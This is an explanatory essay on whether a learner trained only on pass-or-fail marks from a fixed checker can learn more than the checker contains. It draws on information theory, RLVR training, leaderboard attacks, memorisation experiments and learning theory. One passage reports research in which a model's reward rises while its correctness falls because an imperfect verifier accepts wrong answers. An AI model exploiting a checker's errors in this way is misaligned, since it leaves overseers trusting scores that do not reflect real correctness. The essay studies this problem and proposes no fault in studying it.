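# Can a learner trained only against a fixed checker learn more than the checker contains?

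## What a fixed checker contains and what it would mean to learn beyond it

A pupil works through a set of exercises, and a teacher marks each answer "right" or "wrong" using a fixed answer sheet that the pupil never sees. The pupil gets no other feedback. With enough practice, the pupil may get full marks. Could the pupil also learn something that was not on the sheet, and if so, where would that knowledge have come from? The question applies to any learner, and it matters in practice for machine learning, where developers train language models, game-playing programs and theorem provers on this kind of feedback.

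A checker, also called a verifier, is anything fixed in advance that takes a proposed answer and returns a mark, usually pass or fail. If it changes during training, the learner may gain information that the original checker didn't contain. For example, if a teacher amends an answer sheet partway through a course, the amendment adds information from the teacher, and nobody can tell afterwards how much the class would have learned from the original sheet alone.

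### Answer keys and rule checkers

The sealed sheet is an answer key, a finite list of questions with their stored answers. A rule checker stores a procedure instead of answers. For example, a sudoku checker confirms that a finished grid keeps the given digits and that every row, column and box holds each digit once. The same few lines of code work for every sudoku, including those nobody has solved yet.

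In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives Sudoku as an example of a task that is much easier to check than to solve. By contrast, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, unless someone has already done the addition and written down the result. Wei therefore treats an answer key as work done in advance that makes later checking easy. Test cases for computer programs fall between an answer key and a rule. They are a stored list of inputs and expected outputs, but they accept any program that produces those outputs, including programs the test writer never thought of.

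What a checker "contains" depends on the kind of checker. An answer key with 1,000 entries contains 1,000 answers. The sudoku checker in one sense contains only a few lines of code, but in another it contains the solution to every sudoku, because the rules and the starting grid together allow only one way to fill in the rest. Much of the disagreement about learning beyond a checker depends on which of these senses people mean.

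### Being marked and being shown

In training against a checker, the learner repeatedly proposes an answer, the checker marks it, and a training procedure updates the learner. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe the version now common for language models, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes a complete attempt at a problem, known as a rollout. On arithmetic, the checker extracts the final answer and returns 1 or 0. The procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that attempts with high marks become more likely.

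One widely used procedure, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares several attempts at the same question. Four attempts with marks of 1, 0, 1 and 0 get weightings of +1, −1, +1 and −1, and each weighting applies to the whole text of the attempt. The reasoning steps are not marked separately, so a sound derivation and a lucky one that end in the same number get the same reward.

Textbooks distinguish instructive feedback, which shows the learner the answer whatever it proposed, from evaluative feedback, a mark that depends entirely on the proposal. For a true-or-false question the two are equivalent, because "wrong" reveals the answer. For an open question, "wrong" rules out only one candidate from a possibly enormous set, and the learner is marked "right" only after it has produced the answer unaided. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, when every attempt in a group fails, all the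 weightings are zero, so the group's marks do not change the weights even though they ruled some answers out.

Feedback could convey more than a pass or fail mark. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) describes a learner that guesses coin tosses and hears only "match" or "miss". A remark that the guess was too optimistic and that the coin seems to favour tails would convey substantially more. Pass-or-fail marking is designed to convey little information, which makes it possible to count how much the learner receives.

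### Three meanings of "beyond the key"

In the weakest sense, a learner goes beyond an answer key when it correctly answers questions the key does not list. A child who has practised on two hundred marked subtraction sums can usually do a new one. This is easy to test by holding some questions back from training and seeing how the learner does on them. A rule checker lists no questions, so the equivalent test uses puzzles or game positions that never came up in training.

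A learner might also be correct where the key is wrong. Suppose the sheet lists 54 as the product of 7 and 8. A pupil who writes 56 loses a mark, so a pupil who cares about marks learns to write 54. To go beyond the key in this sense, a learner has to resist its own training signal. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse learning from a fixed, imperfect verifier and work out the conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls. They also show that observations made during such training are not, in general, enough to detect the wrong answers the verifier accepts. Their remedy requires audits, a separate source of feedback about correctness. Evidence that a learner has outdone a faulty key therefore also has to come from outside the training loop.

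A learner could also go beyond the checker by solving problems that the checker's maker could not. This is easier to set up with a rule checker than with an answer key, because whoever compiled the key had the answers. Wei's example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. A program can confirm that a proposed arrangement fits and can measure the outer hexagon, though nobody has supplied the best arrangement. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that Wei describes as a clever form of guess-and-check, works on problems of this type.

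A learner can reach one of these achievements without reaching the others. The child who can do subtractions that aren't on the list has not overtaken the teacher. Wei remarks that AlphaEvolve can be seen as overfitting to a single problem, since in scientific discovery one unsolved problem may be all that matters. Such a search can beat every human attempt at that problem and produce nothing that helps with the next. Each of the eight cases below therefore needs a separate verdict for each of the three achievements.

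### How much of the key can reach the learner

Counting what passes from key to learner takes a unit and three definitions. A bit is the information gained by learning the outcome of a fair coin toss. The entropy of an uncertain quantity X is the average number of bits needed to settle it:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)),

where p(x) is the probability that X has the value x. If the correct option in a four-option question is equally likely to be any of the four, its entropy is 2 bits. A key to 1,000 such questions, each set independently of the others, has an entropy of 2,000 bits.

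The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Mutual information is the difference that Y makes:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

Mutual information is the number of bits that one quantity carries about another, and it is the same in both directions. It is never negative and never larger than the smaller of the two quantities' entropies (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Information measures*).

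The third ingredient is the data processing inequality. Suppose that Y depends on X, and that Z depends on X only through Y, as when Z is a summary of the document Y written without access to anything else about X. Then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). Xie writes in *Lecture 4*, "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference." To prove the inequality, suppose somebody reads Y and then Z. Y supplies I(X; Y) bits about X, and Z adds none, because Z depends on X only through Y. The total is therefore I(X; Y) bits. If they read Z first instead, Z supplies I(X; Z) bits, and Y then adds zero or more. The total is the same in either order, so I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; Y).

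Now apply this to the pupil and the sheet. Let K be the key and W the learner's final weights. Let S stand for everything else that goes into training: the starting weights, the questions, and every random draw that the procedure will use. Fix S, and the learner's first proposal follows. The checker marks it, and this mark, M₁, is the first thing in the whole process that depends on the key. S and M₁ together determine the first update and the second proposal, which receives the mark M₂, and so on up to Mₙ. At the end, W is a function of S and the n marks. Given S, then, the key influences the weights only by way of the marks, and the data processing inequality yields

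I(K; W | S) ≤ I(K; M₁, …, Mₙ | S) ≤ H(M₁, …, Mₙ | S) ≤ n bits.

The middle step holds because information never exceeds entropy, and the last holds because n pass-or-fail marks can form at most 2ⁿ patterns. I(K; W | S) is also at most H(K), the entropy of the key, because the learner can't learn more about the key than there is to know.

After 500 marks, a learner has at most 500 bits of information from training about the 2,000-bit key. If it makes sixteen attempts at every question, it receives 16,000 marks, and the key's 2,000 bits become the tighter limit. Real training may fall well short of both limits, because a mark whose outcome was nearly certain beforehand carries much less than a bit. For checkers that err at random, Yueksel (2026), in *Verification with Transfer*, calculates that n marks carry at most n times the checker's capacity. Capacity is the most information a single mark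 can convey, and random errors reduce it to less than one bit.

The bound counts only the marks given inside the training loop. A developer who trains several copies of a model and keeps the one that scores best on the key adds a second channel for information about the verifier. Mao and colleagues calculate that a choice among N finished candidates can carry at most log₂ N bits of this information, or three bits for eight candidates.

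They caution that a single bit can decide between a perfect candidate and a poor one, and this caveat applies to the whole calculation. The bound limits information about the key, not test scores. Suppose a model can already solve nearly every problem on an exam but writes its answers in a form that the checker rejects. A handful of marks from the checker might be enough to settle which form it accepts, and the model's score would then rise from almost nothing to almost full without violating the bound. The bound also places no limit on what the learner knew at the start, because it is conditioned on S, so information already in S does not count toward it.

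### Why the bound leaves the question open

In the example of the four-option questions, somebody might as well have drawn the correct options from a hat. Most questions worth asking are different, because the question itself fixes the answer. Take a 600-digit number that is the product of two primes, and ask for the smaller prime. Exactly one number is correct. If X is the problem and Y its answer, then

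H(Y | X) = 0.

Mao and colleagues put this equation at the centre of their account of what training does. Once a learner has the problem, the answer adds no information in Claude Shannon's sense. Xie's lecture gives the general result that one can recover a quantity from data without error exactly when its conditional entropy given the data is zero. But recovering it may take an impractical amount of computation. For example, no known method would factor a well-chosen 600-digit product of two primes on ordinary computers in a reasonable time.

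Conditioning on S can make the bound zero even when the learner still has much to learn. Suppose the key belongs to a mathematics examination and S includes the questions. The questions determine the key, so H(K | S) = 0, and training can deliver no information about the key, however many marks the learner receives. This result is correct but nearly useless. Mao and colleagues decline to use an equation of this kind to express what their own training runs leave out because, they argue, it would hold however the model had been trained. The bound is also zero for a rule checker whose rules are public. A program that starts with the rules of chess has nothing left to learn about the checker, but it may still play terribly.

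Counting outcomes instead of probabilities still gives a limit. With S fixed, n marks lead to at most 2ⁿ different sets of final weights, whatever answers the key contains and however hard its questions are. The starting weights, the questions and the update procedure determine the possible learners in advance, and training selects one of them. This is a real restriction when marks are few, since ten marks select from at most 1,024 possible learners. With 300 marks, the number of possible learners can exceed the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The count doesn't show how good the best of these learners is, or whether anyone, including the key's maker, could have written down its weights without running the training.

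### Three answers people give

One answer is that the checker sets an upper limit on what the learner can learn. *Odds Law* (2026) states this as a theorem, treating a verifier as a channel from whether an answer is correct to a verdict. If several verifiers all work from the same evidence, their combined verdict cannot be more reliable than the best decision based on that evidence, no matter how many there are. This follows from the data processing inequality, but how restrictive the limit is remains less clear. For a mathematical problem, the evidence includes the problem itself, which determines whether a proposed answer is correct, so the best decision would always be right. The theorem then limits only what a learner with unlimited computing power could do.

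Nottingham defends the inequality differently in a blog post, while admitting to high uncertainty. Nottingham argues that people who claim processing has added information have usually brought that information in through their choice of processing function. For instance, someone who breaks a cipher by trying every key still has to recognise which output is readable text, and that takes knowledge of the language. The objection is stronger against language models, which have absorbed a vast amount of text before the checker first marks their work, than against a learner that starts from random weights and the rules of a game.

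Another view is that training only brings out what the learner already had. The marks raise the probability of good answers that the base model, the model after pretraining on text but before reward training, would already have produced occasionally. Mao and colleagues review two findings from 2025 that support this view. Yue and colleagues found that reward training can improve results when a model gets few attempts at each problem, but that the base model solves a wider range of problems when given many attempts. Zhao and colleagues found that reward training amplifies patterns established during pretraining. Mao and colleagues note that neither finding shows that a limited number of attempts uncovers everything a model could learn to do, or that correct marks supply no information about the task.

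The remaining answer is that computation itself produces knowledge that neither the checker nor the learner had. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a conflict between familiar facts and the standard theory, in which a deterministic process cannot meaningfully add information. Mathematicians derive new results from axioms they already had. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from the rules alone, without records of human play, became stronger than any person. Finzi and colleagues think it would be clearly wrong to say that it learned little or nothing. They propose measuring information relative to an observer with limited computing power. Computation can increase information on such a measure, and they call theirs epiplexity.

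Their argument changes the definition of information but leaves the inequality standing, so a defender of the ceiling can accept it and still reply that nothing has been learned about the key. That reply is strongest when the questions give no clue to the answers. If the answers in the key were chosen at random, thinking about question 17 won't improve the guess at its answer, and all information about the key has to come from the marks.

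## An answer key with no pattern

Suppose someone makes an answer key for 100 questions by rolling a fair four-sided die to choose A, B, C or D for each one. Each answer has an entropy of 2 bits, so the whole key has 200 bits, and the learner can get them only from the marks.

### What one mark is worth

The learner proposes B for the first question. With probability 1/4 the mark is "right", and the uncertainty about that answer falls from 2 bits to zero. With probability 3/4 the mark is "wrong", which leaves three equally likely options and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of uncertainty, so the learner gains 0.415 bits. The average gain is 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 0.415, or about 0.81 bits.

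The same steps work for any proposal. If it has probability p of being right, the mark "right" carries −log₂ p bits and the mark "wrong" carries −log₂(1 − p). Weighting each by how often it occurs gives

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is the entropy of the mark. It peaks at one bit when p = 1/2 and falls to zero when the learner is certain to pass or certain to fail.

A learner that sees the right answer instead of a mark gains −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it had given to that answer. For the four-option question this is always 2 bits. On average, the answer gives at least as much information as a mark, because anyone who sees the answer can work out the mark. This holds even though −log₂ p is smaller than H(p) when p is above 1/2. In that range, −log₂ p covers only the cases where the learner's favourite is correct, and the learner gains more bits from the answer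 in the other cases.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to training language models in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*. Many of their training problems produced lopsided results, such as one success in eight attempts, a pass rate at which a mark carries 0.54 bits. To move results towards an even split, they had the model continue from the opening of an earlier successful attempt on hard problems and from the opening of a failed one on easy problems. A 14-billion-parameter model then reached the ordinary method's best score on a software-engineering benchmark in about half the time. Three other measures of training signal also peak at or near an even split, so the speed-up doesn't show that entropy was the measure that mattered.

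### Recovering the whole key

To find the answer to a four-option question, the learner tries the options in turn. It needs one mark with probability 1/4, two with probability 1/4, and three with probability 1/2, because a third "wrong" shows that the remaining option is correct. The average is 2.25 marks per question, so the learner needs about 225 marks to recover the whole key. The n-bit bound requires at least 200. The learner needs about 25 more than that because it can propose only one option at a time. If it could ask "is it A or B?", two marks would be enough for each question.

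The learner now gets full marks on all 100 questions. The author then rolls the die for question 101. The learner has a 25% chance of getting it right, the same as before training, because the first 100 rolls don't affect the next one.

The learner can't go beyond this key in the other two ways either. If the author rolled C for question 40 but accidentally wrote down D, the learner will learn D, because nothing in the questions or the other answers could reveal the mistake. The learner also can't solve a problem that the author failed to solve, because the author rolled every answer at random and there were no problems to solve.

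### When the right answer is rare

With four options, a mark gives the learner a sizable fraction of the information in the answer. If the author instead draws each answer from 100,000 possibilities, a learner that sees the answer gains 16.6 bits. A learner that proposes one candidate and gets a mark gains about 0.00018 bits on average, some 92,000 times less. Most of that average comes from the one guess in 100,000 that is right.

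Yueksel calculates that a learner needs 2ᵏ − 1 verifications to be certain of a k-bit answer when all values are equally likely. That is three for a four-option question and more than a million for a 20-bit answer. The usual remedy is to solve easier, related tasks first, because their answers can rule out many candidates at once. In the best case, each bit from such a task halves the number of verifications needed, but an answer key made by rolling dice has no related tasks.

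In practice, a network can use its marks less efficiently than this arithmetic allows. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a post on a personal blog, reports a small experiment in which a network had to memorise one random value between 1 and N. When the training data included the value, the network needed two episodes whatever N was. With only right-or-wrong marks, it needed 19 episodes for N = 10, 129 for N = 100 and 599 for N = 500. For N = 100, a learner that never repeated a wrong guess would need about 50 marks on average, while random guessing with repeats takes 100 on average to hit the value once. The network therefore behaved more like a learner that guesses at random each time than one that avoids its past wrong guesses.

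### Climbing a leaderboard with random guesses

Contestants in machine-learning competitions can learn about an answer key without learning anything else. They predict labels for a set of test items, and the organiser compares each submission with hidden labels and publishes the score on a leaderboard. The checker returns one number for the whole list of answers instead of a mark for each.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a contestant who ignores the test items. The contestant submits k random lists of zeros and ones as guesses at n hidden labels, keeps the lists that score at least one half, and builds a final list by taking the majority vote of the kept lists for each label. The final list's score exceeds one half by an amount of order √(k/n).

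To see why, suppose there are 4,000 hidden labels. A random list matches about 2,000 of them, with a standard deviation of about 32. The contestant keeps the lucky lists, which match about 2,025 on average, so each kept list has roughly a 50.6% chance of being right about any given label. One such list is nearly useless, but all of them share the slight bias towards the truth. When k kept lists vote on n labels, the bias in the vote grows in proportion to k/√n, while the random scatter grows only as √k, so the ratio of bias to scatter grows as √(k/n). With 400 submissions, a normal approximation puts the final public score at about 57%.

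The method does not improve accuracy on new labels. Blum and Hardt simulated a competition with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. On the other 8,000, the final list was still no better than coin tosses and got about half of them wrong. The public scores did not depend on those labels, so choosing lists by score could not improve accuracy on them.

The contestant also wastes most of the information in the scores. Recording only whether each list beat one half takes 400 bits, but fewer than 60 bits about 4,000 coin tosses are enough to get 57% of them right. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, point to methods that can reconstruct all n hidden labels from on the order of n/log n submissions, given two classes and exact scores. For moderate numbers of submissions, their bound implies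 that the same gain over guessing takes at least about m times as many submissions with m classes as with two, up to logarithmic factors, although naming one of m labels takes only log₂ m bits.

Feldman and colleagues' results may help explain why popular benchmarks have held up better than the worst case suggests. ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, has 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images. Their best attack, which started from a good model's predictions, inflated the score by about 3% with 5,000 queries.

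Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder mechanism, restricts what the organiser publishes. When a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old best, and the contestant can't tell how far the submission fell short. Each improvement makes it less likely that the next random list will beat the best score by the margin, so random lists soon stop yielding new information. In the simulated attack, the number of improvements grew only with the logarithm of k.

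The proof of the general guarantee counts possible histories, much as one can count the learners that n marks could produce. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a margin of 0.01 the contestant can make only about a hundred improvements, however many submissions they make. The times and scores of those improvements describe the whole history. The length of this description grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, so the contestant has little room to fit the hidden labels. With a suitable margin, the leaderboard's error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). The guarantee weakens if one person opens several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound under which the number of hidden labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

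### Secrets planted in training data

Unlike the leaderboard contestant, a language model in training doesn't keep perfect records or combine them deliberately. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much of a random key such a model retains in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to a model whose own weights stay frozen. The adapter had 2.2 million parameters, and the model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, had half a billion.

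The main task was to copy a field from a fictitious personnel record in the prompt. The experimenters mixed in questions such as "What is the code of user80400?", each with a random answer that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Some of these answers were two-digit codes, containing 6.6 bits each, and others were eight-digit identifiers, containing 26.4. The experimenters trained one copy of the adapter with supervised learning, which directly raises the probability of the correct answer. They trained another with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), using eight attempts per prompt and a reward of 1 for each attempt that began with the right answer. Both copies made three passes through the same 2,000 prompts, and the experimenters repeated everything with three random seeds.

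The measure of memory comes from data compression. If a trained model gives a secret s the probability P(s), an ideal code based on the model needs ℓ(s) = −log₂ P(s) bits to write the secret down. Someone who knows only that s came from a set of |S| equally likely values needs log₂ |S|. The stored information is the saving,

m(s) = max(0, log₂ |S| − ℓ(s)).

For example, if a model assigns a probability of one half to the correct two-digit code, encoding that code with the model takes 1 bit instead of 6.6, so the model has stored 5.6 bits.

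Both adapters answered every held-out copying question correctly. However, supervised training stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit secrets and 60% of those in the eight-digit ones, while GRPO stored none of either. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to how rarely the model produced the secrets. It never produced an eight-digit identifier, so it was never rewarded for one. For a two-digit code planted 64 times, between 0 and 10 of its 1,536 attempts were correct.

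Rare success fully explains the eight-digit result, but the two-digit codes suggest a second loss of information. A single "right" identifies a code completely, yet for the secret that the model guessed correctly ten times, the code length fell by only 0.48 bits. The update procedure left nearly all of the information out of the weights. The settings may partly explain this, since the experimenters used a learning rate for GRPO that was a tenth of the supervised one and penalized drift from the original model. The measure also hides small gains. The model started at an average of 9.1 bits per two-digit code, worse than a uniform guess, because it gave some probability to answers that weren't two-digit codes. A fall to 8.9 bits therefore counts as zero.

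The adapter had more than enough room for the planted secrets, so capacity was not the problem. To measure capacity, Tan and colleagues trained other adapters on random sequences of 64 tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. Each sequence held 704 bits and had no pattern to exploit, so any compression below 704 bits had to come from memory. LoRA adapters stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter on a small test model, and about 2 to 2.5 on Qwen2.5 models. At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter in the secrets experiment could hold over four million bits, while the secrets totaled about a thousand.

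GRPO stores answers that the model produces often. On three-digit addition, where the original model was already right 77% of the time, Tan and colleagues estimate that GRPO stored about 57 bits specific to the 2,000 training examples, compared with 193 for supervised training at the same accuracy.

The evidence comes from one small model, and the percentages probably depend on the set-up. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, found that models could reproduce a planted secret while it was in the input but fail to recall it afterwards, even after extensive repetition. Recall could become reliable when training required the model to predict the secret, as Tan and colleagues' supervised training did. Another test of reward training supports the GRPO result, though its secrets were in documents rather than an answer key. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) reports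 that random strings planted in the documents were almost impossible to detect in the trained model, with a detection score of 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5.

*Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes a reward-trained mathematics model that reproduced some of its training questions word for word. This doesn't conflict with the count of bits per mark, because that count covers only the answers in the key, and the learner also receives the questions in full.

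How rare an answer is also depends on what the learner knew before this training began. A capital city or a date of birth may be as arbitrary as a die roll, but a language model may have seen it in pretraining. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correct answers to factual questions, with no written reasoning allowed, and tested them on facts that the training questions did not cover. On one set of questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 21% to 34%. Given 256 attempts, the original models could usually produce the facts that the trained models had started getting right, so the gain came mostly from the starting weights. Training only on questions that a model had previously failed in all 128 attempts, about 18% of the data, gave about 83% of the full improvement, because some correct answers eventually turned up and the rewards made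 them more common. On SimpleQA, a harder set on which the original models scored only 4 to 5%, reward training produced no meaningful improvement.

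## An answer key that follows a rule

Suppose the author of an answer key derives every answer from one rule instead of rolling dice. The questions cover 1,048,576 (2²⁰) positions on a line, and each asks whether a position is at or past a cut-off. The author chose the cut-off at random from these positions, with each equally likely. The correct answer is "no" for every position before the cut-off and "yes" for the rest.

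The learner knows that there is one cut-off but not where it is. It starts at position 524,288 and proposes "yes". If the mark is "right", the cut-off is in the first half of the line, and if it is "wrong", the cut-off is in the second half. The learner then tries the middle of the remaining half, and so on. After marks on only 20 questions, it has narrowed 2²⁰ candidates down to one and can answer all of the million or so questions.

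This is consistent with the n-bit bound. The cut-off determines every answer, so the key's entropy is only 20 bits, and each mark gave the learner one bit. If the author had written down only those 20 answers, the learner would have gone beyond the key in the weakest of the three senses, by answering questions the key doesn't list.

An author who knows the cut-off needs only two entries, such as "no" for position 700,000 and "yes" for position 700,001. Two yes-or-no answers hold at most two bits, but locating the cut-off takes 20 bits. The rest comes from the author's choice of questions, since the learner sees the questions in full. The n-bit bound doesn't count this information because it treats the questions as fixed.

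### How many random examples are enough

Learners seldom choose their own questions. More often the questions arrive at random, and the learner settles on a rule that fits all the answers so far. Let H be its hypothesis class, the set of rules it is able or inclined to consider, and let |H| be the number of rules in it. Suppose that H includes the true rule and that the key has no mistakes. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H that fits m random examples is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new questions from the same source, provided that

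m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of questions fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε. It fits all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the probability that any of them fits all m examples is below |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula.

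With 2²⁰ rules and ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives 1,847 examples, less than 0.2% of the questions. Squaring the number of rules, to about a trillion, adds only about 1,400 examples, because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of rules.

For cut-off rules, the formula overestimates how many examples are needed. A rule with an error above 1% puts the cut-off too far to one side, and it can fit the examples only if none of them falls in the 1% of positions next to the true cut-off on that side. With m examples, the probability of such a gap on either side is at most 2 × 0.99ᵐ, so 530 examples are enough. That number is the same however many positions the line has, even infinitely many.

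The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension extends this reasoning to other infinite classes. It is the largest number d of questions for which the rules in H can produce all 2ᵈ patterns of answers. For cut-offs d is 1, because no cut-off gives "yes" at one position and "no" at a later one. The corresponding guarantee needs a number of examples of order

(1/ε)(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)).

If H contains every possible pattern of answers to N questions, then d = N, and the learner has to see nearly all the answers, as with the dice-rolled key.

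### What the learner has to bring

The no-free-lunch theorem covers a learner that has no reason to favour any pattern of answers. If a learner is shown the answers to some yes-or-no questions and tested on the rest, it gets exactly half of the test questions right, averaged over all possible answer sheets. The proof pairs answer sheets that differ only in the answer to one test question. The learner is shown the same answers in both cases, so it gives the same reply to that question, which is right on one sheet and wrong on the other.

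Suppose a key lists 2, 4 and 8 as the answers to questions 1, 2 and 3. Doubling fits these entries and gives 16 as the fourth answer. The formula n² − n + 2 also fits them but gives 14. Since the key fits both rules equally well, a pupil who writes 16 is relying on a preference for some rules over others that the pupil had before any answers were marked.

In the cut-off example, this contribution can be measured in bits. An arbitrary list of 2²⁰ yes-or-no answers takes 1,048,576 bits to specify. Assuming a single cut-off leaves only 2²⁰ possible lists, so the assumption supplies all but 20 of those bits and the marks supply the rest. The million extra answers therefore follow from the key only when it is combined with the hypothesis class.

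If the assumption is false, the learner may not find out from its marks. Suppose the true answer is "yes" for every even position and "no" for every odd one. The learner tries position 524,288, then 262,144, halving each time until it reaches 2, and every answer is "yes". Its twentieth mark shows that the answer at position 1 is "no". All 20 answers fit a cut-off at position 2, so the learner answers "yes" everywhere else and gets about half the questions wrong.

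The theorem weights all answer sheets equally, although nearly all of them look random. The questions people ask tend to have more regular answers, so a learner that favours simple rules can get far more than half of them right. This common objection is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the theorem makes learning impossible. But the regularity is a fact about the world, and the learner's preference for simple rules comes from its design or earlier experience, so neither comes from the key.

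### When the information falls short

Fano's inequality limits what a learner can do with too little information. Suppose the rules in H are equally likely and the learner has I bits of information about which one is true. Its probability of naming the wrong rule satisfies

P(error) ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂|H|.

With 10 bits of information and 2²⁰ rules, the error is at least 1 − 11/20, or 45%. We can prove the inequality for this case by counting the bits someone would need to identify the true rule after seeing the learner's guess. They need one bit to learn whether the guess is right and, if it is wrong, at most 20 more to identify the rule. The average message is therefore at most 1 + 20 × P(error) bits. The learner's 10 bits of information leave 10 bits of uncertainty about the rule, so the average can't be below 10 bits, and P(error) must be at least 9/20.

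The limit is nearly exact here. A source that reveals the whole rule half the time and nothing otherwise delivers 10 bits on average and leaves an error just under 50%. A sharper formula in Yueksel's paper, which gives the least information needed for a given chance of success, also puts the lowest possible error at 45%.

Ten yes-or-no marks are much less effective for identifying the exact rule. In the cut-off example, they leave 1,024 candidates, so the learner has a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the right one. But it can answer more than 99.9% of the questions correctly, because the candidates all lie within 1,024 positions of each other. Fano's inequality limits how often a learner can identify the exact rule, but a learner that fails to do so may still get a very high test score.

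### Enough information, too much computation

A learner can also have all the information it needs but be unable to use it. In a parity problem, each question is a string of, say, 1,000 zeros and ones. The key's author has secretly chosen some positions in the string, and the answer is "odd" or "even" according to how many ones appear there. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rules, but if the key has no errors, slightly more than 1,000 random examples are usually enough to determine the right one. A computer can find it quickly by treating each example as a linear equation and solving them all together with the elimination method taught in school.

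Now suppose that a random tenth of the answers are wrong. Each answer carries about 0.53 bits instead of one, but 3,000 examples are still more than enough to identify the rule. The true rule disagrees with about 300 of the answers, and with overwhelming probability every wrong rule disagrees with more than 500, so the learner only has to find the rule with the fewest disagreements. But elimination no longer works, because adding equations together also combines their errors, and trying the rules one by one would take far too long. The fastest known methods take time that grows almost exponentially with the length of the string. Cryptographers have designed ciphers on the assumption that no efficient method exists, though nobody has proved that assumption.

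Yueksel uses parity without noise to study what solved tasks reveal about a new one. A hidden string of bits determines both the easier "source" tasks and the new "target" task. Suppose the target answer includes a hidden bit a. One source task reveals whether a equals another hidden bit b, and a second reveals b. Neither result alone gives any information about a, but together they determine it. The learner therefore has to learn b, even though b is not part of the answer.

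If the target answer has k bits and the solved tasks settle ρ of them, the best possible chance of success with n marks and a final guess is

min{1, (n + 1) × 2^(ρ − k)}.

If the source tasks settle seven bits of a 10-bit answer, the learner has a one in eight chance of answering correctly without any marks, and is certain to with seven marks. Without the source tasks, it would need 1,023 marks to be certain. A key to easy questions can therefore contain most of the answer to a hard question that it doesn't list, provided the learner knows how the questions are related. If the checker makes no errors and the source tasks don't depend on its marks, a learner with a fixed limit on each kind of step loses nothing by solving all the source tasks first.

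Yueksel then trained a small transformer from scratch on problems of this kind and calculated how much of the information in the solved tasks it used. With 5 hidden bits, the network used all of it. The share fell to 84% with 6 hidden bits, 49% with 7, 14% with 8, and zero with 11. Elimination would have solved all of these problems almost instantly. With 8 hidden bits, the network needed about 21 guesses on average to find an answer, compared with about two for ideal use of the same information. In a separate test, longer training helped on three of six problem sets, so the percentages partly depend on how long the network trained. Yueksel makes no claim about pretrained language models.

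### Keys made backwards

An author can sometimes write a correct key to questions they couldn't solve, by starting from the answers. For instance, they can multiply two 300-digit primes, then list the product as the question and the smaller prime as the answer. An author who couldn't factor any of the products could still easily write a thousand such questions. A learner that worked out from this key how to factor new products would be able to do something the key's author couldn't. This is possible in information-theoretic terms, since each product determines its factors, but no learner is known to have done it. Pass-or-fail marks would be almost useless here, because a guess at a 300-digit prime has practically no chance of being right.

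Backward keys have worked better for calculus. Differentiation is quick and always possible, while integration, finding a function from its derivative, is hard and sometimes has no answer in terms of familiar functions. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, generated random functions, differentiated them, and listed each derivative as a question and the original function as its answer. They trained a transformer on such pairs by showing it the answers, so the experiment tests what a model can learn from a backward key, not how much it can learn from pass-or-fail marks.

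The model solved 98.4% of 500 new questions made in the same way, with one attempt at each. Mathematica solved 84.0% with a limit of 30 seconds per question, Maple 67.4% and Matlab 65.2%. The comparison favours the model, because its training questions came from the same generator as the test. Lample and Charton also built a key in the forward direction, by giving random functions to SymPy, a free algebra program, and keeping those it could integrate. A third method used integration by parts to derive new integrals from ones already in the collection. The table gives the share of new questions for which at least one of the model's 50 best candidates was correct.

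| Training key | New questions made backwards | New questions solved by SymPy |
|---|---|---|
| Backward | 99.7% | 27.5% |
| Backward and by parts | 99.7% | 56.1% |
| Backward, by parts and SymPy | 99.7% | 94.3% |
| SymPy only | 17.2% | 96.2% |

The backward-trained model could not integrate functions as simple as x⁵ sin(x). Its training questions averaged about 70 symbols and their answers about 21, and Lample and Charton say it learned that integration tends to shorten expressions. In SymPy's questions, the answers are usually longer than the questions. The rule the model learned was therefore partly a result of how the answer key was made.

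The model trained only on SymPy's answers could integrate some functions that SymPy could not. But SymPy did better overall on questions made backwards, solving about 30% of them while the model solved 17.2%.

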